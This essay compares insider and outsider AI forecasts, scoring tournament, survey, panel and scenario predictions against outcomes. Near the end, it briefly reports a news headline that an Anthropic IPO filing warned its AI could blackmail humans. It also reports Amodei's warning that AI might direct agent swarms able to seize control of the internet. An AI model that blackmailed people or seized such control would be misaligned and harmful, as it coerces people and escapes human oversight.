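Selective reporting can make unbiased forecasts look strongly biased. Suppose 100 laboratory employees each predict the year a milestone will arrive, their answers are spread evenly over the next ten years, and the milestone arrives in the middle of that range. If journalists report only the ten earliest answers, every forecast in the public record will be too early, even though the group's average was about right.

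Deadlines add a second bias. A record compiled in December 2026 can grade only predictions that have already come due, and predictions that a milestone will arrive soon come due first. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and Altman has said that it will probably arrive before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Neither forecast can be graded yet, so neither can offset Musk's.

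## What have outside forecasters predicted, and what happened?

The public record of laboratory forecasts consists mostly of those that journalists and bloggers chose to repeat. Outside forecasts are easier to grade because tournament and survey organizers write the questions in advance, ask all participants the same questions at the same time, and keep every answer. Most answers also include a number or a probability.

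### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the organisers encouraged accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

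The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

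| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (expert knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast of gold has a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The experts thought gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the scores are close because the gap between them depends on the difference between the forecasts, which is only about six percentage points.

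The four surprises are not independent evidence, because they all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

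Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. This comparison covers every subject in the tournament, and many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which suits simple rules, so it does not show that a trend line would have predicted Olympiad gold.

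### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group much more bullish than the usual expert panel.

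The first half of the survey covered five benchmarks. The last column gives the predicted rise (the median forecast) as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is a forecast of no change.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 | Share of the rise anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
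| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. The margin was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 71.7% while people were still submitting forecasts. Measured from that score, the median was only slightly better than a forecast of no change.

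The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because its final figure of 40% came partly from two errors that offset each other. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards it was about 10% too high, because forecasters overreacted to a jump from 2% to about 24%.

Some respondents' explanations help to show why the Cybench forecasts went wrong. Many of these respondents expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Others thought the problems looked hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

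The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, so the mean Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, about the score from answering 50% each time. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, so respondents were predicting the company's decisions as well as its technology. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

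The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

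By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it, close to the 80% target. On revenue, only 58% did. These figures are a rough guide to calibration. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same event, so one surprise could make many people look overconfident.

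People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the benchmarks than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy likewise had almost no correlation with their long-term views on catastrophic risks. So a good record on next year's benchmarks is not yet a reason to trust a forecaster's date for AGI.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began answering questions in the summer of 2025. Its clearest miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research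 and Development*.

The hardest set contained only 15 problems, so 14% is about two and 33% is five. A commenter on the article noted that the models had already solved three between them, each solving different ones, which makes GPT-5.2's five a smaller advance than it appears from the percentages. Even so, AI models almost immediately reached the score that the median expert expected in five years.

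Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, since the benchmark's questions change. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is on the panel, and his article scores his own forecasts alongside other people's.

The panel did little better on time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. The superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts', with nearly eight months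 to go.

Respondents to the same survey predicted when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, that would happen in early 2027, and at the four-month doubling time of recent estimates, it would have happened in autumn 2026. The experts' date therefore implies a sharp slowdown, which few recent measurements support.

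According to Todd, the panel was also too slow on other questions:

- **FrontierMath:** he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **Revenue:** the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue between them by the end of 2026. The two companies had $100 billion by July.
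- **Use at work:** most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

The panel's best-known forecast, a median date of 2050 for AGI, cannot be scored yet. People often quote it without its condition, which is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. Under the same condition, the forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

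### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She later concluded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she instead chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August, which she reached with help from two AI models.

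| Task | Probability | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player with 50 hours' experience of the card game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not done, but close |
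| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make a simple story game with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a well-regarded one | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper that a top maths or theoretical computer science journal would publish | 20% | Ambiguous |

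Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, after every system had failed the hardest problem in 2025. Whether the forecast of a journal paper came true is ambiguous. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open questions, but when Cotra posted about this on X, several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and felt that AI had beaten the forecast in spirit.

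She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The ten tasks alone give weaker support for that. Her probabilities imply that about five would be complete by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August at an even rate. Three were done or probably done by then, or four counting the journal paper, so progress was between on schedule and a third ahead. But the tasks are not her only evidence, because her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low by early March.

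Cotra also pointed out that her list was biased, because she picked tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is an outside forecast, though its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. It describes one possible future in detail instead of giving a median for each question. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for AGI was later, around 2031, so events could run slower than the scenario without proving his forecast wrong.

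In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. The pace varied across individual results, including one from September 2026 that Todd reports.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
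| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The 65% depends on the method of averaging. The authors averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, because they reasonably thought that computing power should not dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, mainly because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule.

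An error in the original publication caused a bigger difference. Its graph of time horizons did not match the authors' model. The 80% time horizon had progressed at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical model path that reached full coding automation on the scenario's date.

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall estimate to 70–90% and used 75% for their projections. Some of the improvement from 65% to 75% may come from their dropping some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses. They also listed two clear failures: public concern about AI had not grown as they expected, and the Chinese government had not merged its country's AI projects.

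Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their forecasts in both directions. Their dates got later during 2025 and slightly earlier by August 2026, when Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Then, on 5 November, METR published a report based on four of its researchers' 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

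That revision relies heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying the data could help competitors. METR's range for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

The time-horizon forecast will be easier to grade. The scenario's path, as described in the February grading, reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The best published figure in May was 3.1 hours, and doubling every four months would raise it to about 12 hours by the end of December. The scenario's path gets steeper over time, so an early match was weak evidence that later figures would match.

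### Older forecasts, and dates that moved later

The oldest large survey looked accurate for several years. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that by 2023 their median dates had been too early six times and too late six times. They had even predicted 2023 for AI that could write a high-school history essay. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the new group's dates were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached, including some it had reached before the survey began. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results a year later were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predictions.

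Alexander suggests that Grace's two surveys differ because experts may pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, such as six, and repeat it whenever they are asked. That answer made experts look brilliant in the 2016 survey and foolish in the 2022 one. In the six years between the surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if the group had held fixed beliefs about the dates.

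Dates on the forecasting platform Metaculus were less stable. Its users predicted 2055 when it first posted its easier question about general AI. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they moved the date up to 2033. They then made it about 15 years later, for no reason that Alexander could find, and moved it earlier again in the spring of 2022, after Google and DeepMind published papers on two new models. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed it much. At least one of these large moves must have been a mistake. Metaculus has done better on yes-or-no questions about AI. Its forecasts on those beat a simple formula based on how often similar events have happened, though by less than on other subjects.

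Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have mostly moved earlier. The median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2042 in a December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Unbiased forecasts should not keep moving in the same direction, so this is some evidence that the earlier dates were too late, even though the event has not happened. The shift could also reflect a change in fashion among researchers. By its own account, the latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

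### Slow, fast and accurate

Outside forecasters most often underestimated revenue and progress on tests where AI started near zero. Todd gives two reasons for his errors. After progress sped up in 2024, his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought about test scores in percentage points. When progress on a test is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay low for years and then rise quickly.

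Mathematics is the most extreme case. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years, but AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

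Forecasters predicted faster change than occurred when the outcome depended on how people or institutions would respond, as with public concern about AI and *AI 2027*'s forecast of China's AI policy. They also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high and had less room to rise.

Forecasts of how well AI does real work may also be too optimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with figures Google and OpenAI published on their own staff's use of AI. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap comes from METR's timing method, since a specialist can finish a task up to ten times faster than the skilled programmers METR uses. Allowing for a tenfold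 difference still leaves the estimates three or four times too long, if the company figures are comparable.

The most accurate forecasts were made about a year ahead, for quantities that already had a clear trend, such as performance on RE-Bench. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Little had changed in either, so a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate.

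Outsiders also look slow for the reverse of the reason that laboratories look hasty. If someone predicts a mathematical breakthrough for 2054, a breakthrough in 2026 would show that the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2054 has passed. The forecasts of distant dates that can already be graded are therefore mostly the ones that were too slow. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because every question had the same deadline. Its median forecast was clearly too low on three of seven numerical questions (Cybench, OSWorld and revenue), too high on two (SWE-bench Verified and public concern) and almost exactly right on two. That is a much smaller lean towards caution than the headlines about Olympiad gold suggest, although these respondents were also unusually bullish about AI.

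## Who came closer when insiders and outsiders forecast the same thing?

Insider and outsider forecasts can be compared directly only if they concern the same event and deadline and were made before anyone knew the outcome. Very few published forecasts meet that standard. The best-known pair concerns Anthropic's date for powerful AI, and its deadline has not passed. Two expert surveys put identical questions to AI company staff and other experts, but most of the answers can't be checked until 2030 or later. One comparison that already has a result is a METR trial in which software developers and outside experts predicted how much AI tools would help. Every group expected the tools to speed developers up, but they slowed them down.

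### Anthropic's date and a 6% reply

In March 2025 Anthropic announced that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had been firmer two months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes him as saying that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in November 2025 with a probability of about 6%, and assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic meant about 50%. He still thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years and believed society was badly underprepared for it. He is not a complete outsider, since Redwood has worked with Anthropic on safety research.

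Greenblatt doubted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027 mainly because measured trends pointed to a later date, but much of the disagreement concerns what happens once AI does most of the engineering at an AI company. People who expect fast progress think AI would then speed up its own development, and powerful AI would follow within months. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but only once AI was more capable. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He also expected the last few skills to be the hardest to automate, and thought powerful AI might come one to four years after engineering was fully automated. Even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would have bet against powerful AI in early 2027.

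He considered several reasons why the trends might mislead. A breakthrough could speed everything up, but he thought breakthroughs that large came about once a decade. Growth in time horizons could accelerate, but it would have to do so almost immediately to meet Anthropic's date. He was more sympathetic to a simpler objection, that in eighteen months AI systems had gone from barely managing multi-step software work to doing it decently, although companies had not yet trained them specifically for long tasks. Partly for that reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

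### The path to March 2027

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen along the way for its forecast to come true. He started from the scenario in *AI 2027*, which reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario described for June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario's events to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each stage had to take about 60% of its original time.

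| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not stated | Virtually all AI research and development |
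| March 2027 | Not stated | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

He gave concrete tests for some of these dates. He predicted that by June, AI would usually succeed at writing efficient, production-ready software for running a large model on Amazon's own chips. By October or November, it would usually manage huge projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch in another language without losing performance.

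Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set the checkpoints. He assumed smooth progress, so a company that expected a sudden breakthrough could miss all of them and still be right in March 2027. Missing them is evidence against Anthropic's date only to the extent that he reconstructed its reasoning correctly.

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 on the path, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks close to a day long. METR's time horizons reached the levels he had projected for December by May, at 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours for 80%. He also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion by the start of May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that figure in July 2026. The outsider's forecasts of time horizons and revenue were therefore seven to ten months too slow.

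The path was still far higher than that. Greenblatt's halving for real company work turns 16 hours into eight, or one working day. The path reached that level in March, so in spring 2026 progress was on the path or at most a couple of months behind it. But the path then rose tenfold in three months, from a day's work to two weeks' work, which means doubling in less than a month. Recent estimates of the actual doubling time are about four months. At that rate, eight hours in May becomes about 16 hours in September, when the path was at many months of work. Even if "many months" means only three, the path was about 30 times too high.

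The September figure is an extrapolation, because METR's tests contain too few long tasks to measure horizons reliably beyond 16 hours. The halving was a guess, but neither is likely to be off by a factor of thirty.

Greenblatt had written in advance that if progress fell between his forecast and the path, he would move his own dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its date later.

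### Faster engineers and faster progress

A second comparison seems to show the path failing again, but it is less useful than it looks because it compares engineers' speed with the pace of AI progress. On the path, engineers would be working five times as fast by September 2026. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, and reported no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress that it could attribute to AI.

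But the two figures measure different things. Greenblatt's speed-up is the benefit a company would get if its engineers thought, typed and talked that many times faster. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, experiments that take a fixed time to run, and good ideas.

Engineers can become much faster while overall progress speeds up far less. As a simple model, suppose engineering takes 46% of the time needed for an advance and nothing else gets faster. If engineers become ten times as fast, the advance takes 54% + 4.6% = 58.6% of the original time, so progress is 1.7 times as fast, which matches Greenblatt's estimate. If they become five times as fast, it takes 54% + 9.2% = 63.2%, and progress is about 1.6 times as fast. A company could therefore have reached the September checkpoint for engineers without doubling its rate of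 progress.

The system card therefore cannot show whether engineers were five times as fast, and neither can the staff estimates. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the March poll would put the company well ahead of the path's figure of 1.8, but the staff were estimating output and Greenblatt was estimating speed. Task lengths are better evidence, and they count against the path.

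METR's later estimate from inside Anthropic is closer to the quantity in the system card. It put the pace at double the old one, with AI causing about 80% of the increase. If the increase divides up that simply, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That is just below the threshold, but METR's range includes values well above it.

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that near-future models could substantially automate AI development, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The forecast path had AI doing virtually all research engineering two months later. A company that close to full automation would probably not describe substantial automation as still to come, but this is weak evidence because lawyers draft risk warnings cautiously.

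### What arrival or a miss would prove

Greenblatt proposed calling the forecast clearly false only at the start of July 2027, so either side could still prove more accurate, though the two outcomes would not be equally informative.

The standard measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*, which divides the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it. If powerful AI arrives on time, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.06, or about 8.3 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 50%. If it does not, the ratio is 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 6%.

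A reader who starts out thinking that the two forecasters are equally likely to be the better guide to AI should put about 89% on the 50% forecaster if the milestone is reached by the forecast date, but only about 65% on the 6% forecaster if it is not. Balancing one arrival would take between three and four independent misses, because an arrival favors the 50% forecaster by a factor of about 8.3, while each miss favors the 6% forecaster by a factor of about 1.9. Repeating the same forecast for the same event each year would not provide independent misses.

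Greenblatt accepted this. He wrote that a calibrated 50% forecast has a substantial chance of failing, so a single failure should not change anyone's mind very much, but he thought that people who made the forecast should admit that it was false. If Anthropic meant 25% rather than 50%, the ratios fall to about 4.2 to 1 after an arrival and 1.25 to 1 after a miss. A miss would then be almost no evidence of who forecasts better, so vague wording can protect a forecaster from being judged on a miss.

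The checkpoints were supposed to provide earlier evidence. Greenblatt said that if engineers had been three times as fast in June 2026, with AI usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. So he would still have thought the insider's date unlikely after seeing half of the predicted path come true.

### Anthropic's date now

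Amodei's more recent wording is conditional. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The March 2025 announcement pointed to about January 2027, then 22 months away. The middle of the new range is about December 2027, which was 18 months away when he wrote. The expected wait had shortened by only about four months in fifteen. This comparison is rough, since one statement was an expectation and the other a condition. But the date moved about 11 months later while progress on most measures ran ahead of outsiders' forecasts, which suggests that the original date was too early.

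Amodei has since given a nearer date for one dangerous ability. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he warned in September that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet, perhaps in as little as six months and possibly within a year. He attached no probability to the warning.

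Anthropic's staff do not all share the company's date. In 2025, Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder, who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many others there expected it only somewhat later. In 2026, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Claude, forecast broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. That is close to the middle of Amodei's new range and about a year later than the date Anthropic gave the public in 2025.

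### Company staff, other experts and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers largely predict similar futures. It compared the four groups' forecasts in the first three surveys of its expert panel, in 2025, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. If working at an AI company gave people a more accurate or more optimistic view of the future, their forecasts should differ from those of other experts.

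Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the 5% level, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But the comparisons overlap because the same people answered all the questions, and one unusually bullish group could account for several results. The data are consistent with either small differences between groups or none.

The industry group is also a poor stand-in for insiders. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), and Nvidia mainly makes chips. If those 20 gave an event a probability 20 points higher than the other 56 did, the whole group's average would be only about five points higher than that of the 56, a difference that a survey of this size could easily miss.

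Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, made a cleaner comparison between a group recruited from the organisations that build the most advanced models and groups of academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. In every group the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, while governments and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% over the medium term. The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them.

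AI company staff don't know much about economic growth, so the study tests their general optimism more than their inside knowledge. The respondents also had to assume "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and experts still forecast growth of only about 4% a year. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve, so people who agree on the date of a milestone can still disagree about its effects.

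The leaders of AI companies are much further from the panel than industry staff are:

- **General ability:** Amodei's January 2025 statement put AI better than almost everyone at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. The average panel expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks.
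- **Jobs:** Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, which is below the 6.8% that the existing trend implies but is still growth.
- **Mathematics:** The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A system at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in 2027 would presumably do so much sooner.

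In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems. If the proof survives checking, the result favours the leaders' forecasts on mathematics. On jobs, the panel's forecast has been closer so far, although Amodei's range runs until 2030. Neither comparison uses matched forecasts, because the leaders were not answering the panel's questions.

The leaders also disagree with one another. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that something that could reasonably be called AGI might arrive in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. That means 2030 at the earliest, at least three years after Anthropic's date. Insider forecasts therefore vary widely from one company's chief executive to another, and the staff's forecasts are different again.

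### A forecast that everyone got wrong

METR's trial of AI coding tools is the clearest test of insiders against outsiders, although the insiders were programmers forecasting their own work, not staff at an AI laboratory. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked for about five years on average on the large software projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

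Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts, 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

| Who | Predicted change in time | Gap from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | −24% | 43 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
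| Economics experts | −39% | 58 points |
| Developers, after the work | −20% | 39 points |

The developers came closer than either group of experts, perhaps because they knew how well they already understood their own code and how little a tool could add. But all three groups expected a clear speedup, and AI slowed the work down. The last row, which matters more for interpreting reports from inside AI companies, shows that the developers still believed after finishing the work that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Direct experience had corrected almost none of their error. If the staff in Anthropic's poll misjudge AI's effect in the same way, their estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

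The trial covered only experienced developers working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and plausible effects ranged from 2% to 39% slower. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and more developers, and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% faster. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

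By then METR had trouble finding people who would work without AI. Many developers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured. The speed-up that the returning developers predicted in early 2025 was wrong at the time, but it may have become roughly right within about a year.

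### Older predictions

Long before AI laboratories published their own dates, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They found no clear difference between the predictions of experts and those of non-experts. Over a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts made such predictions too, and a date that stays the same distance away for decades carries little information about the technology.

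AI Impacts, the research project behind Katja Grace's surveys, later corrected the dataset and separated researchers who were trying to build AGI from other AI researchers. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI earlier, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by decades among the most pessimistic. This difference may not come from anything they learned on the job, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it.

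Nobody can say which group was closer on the event itself, because most of the forecast dates are still in the future and those that have passed were too early. But AI Impacts also compared the dataset, which is mostly voluntary public statements, with surveys that similar people answered in private. The surveys gave median dates about a decade later. A gap like that would make a company's leaders, who speak in public, look more bullish than its staff even if they all believed the same thing.

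## How well do people in other fields forecast their own projects?

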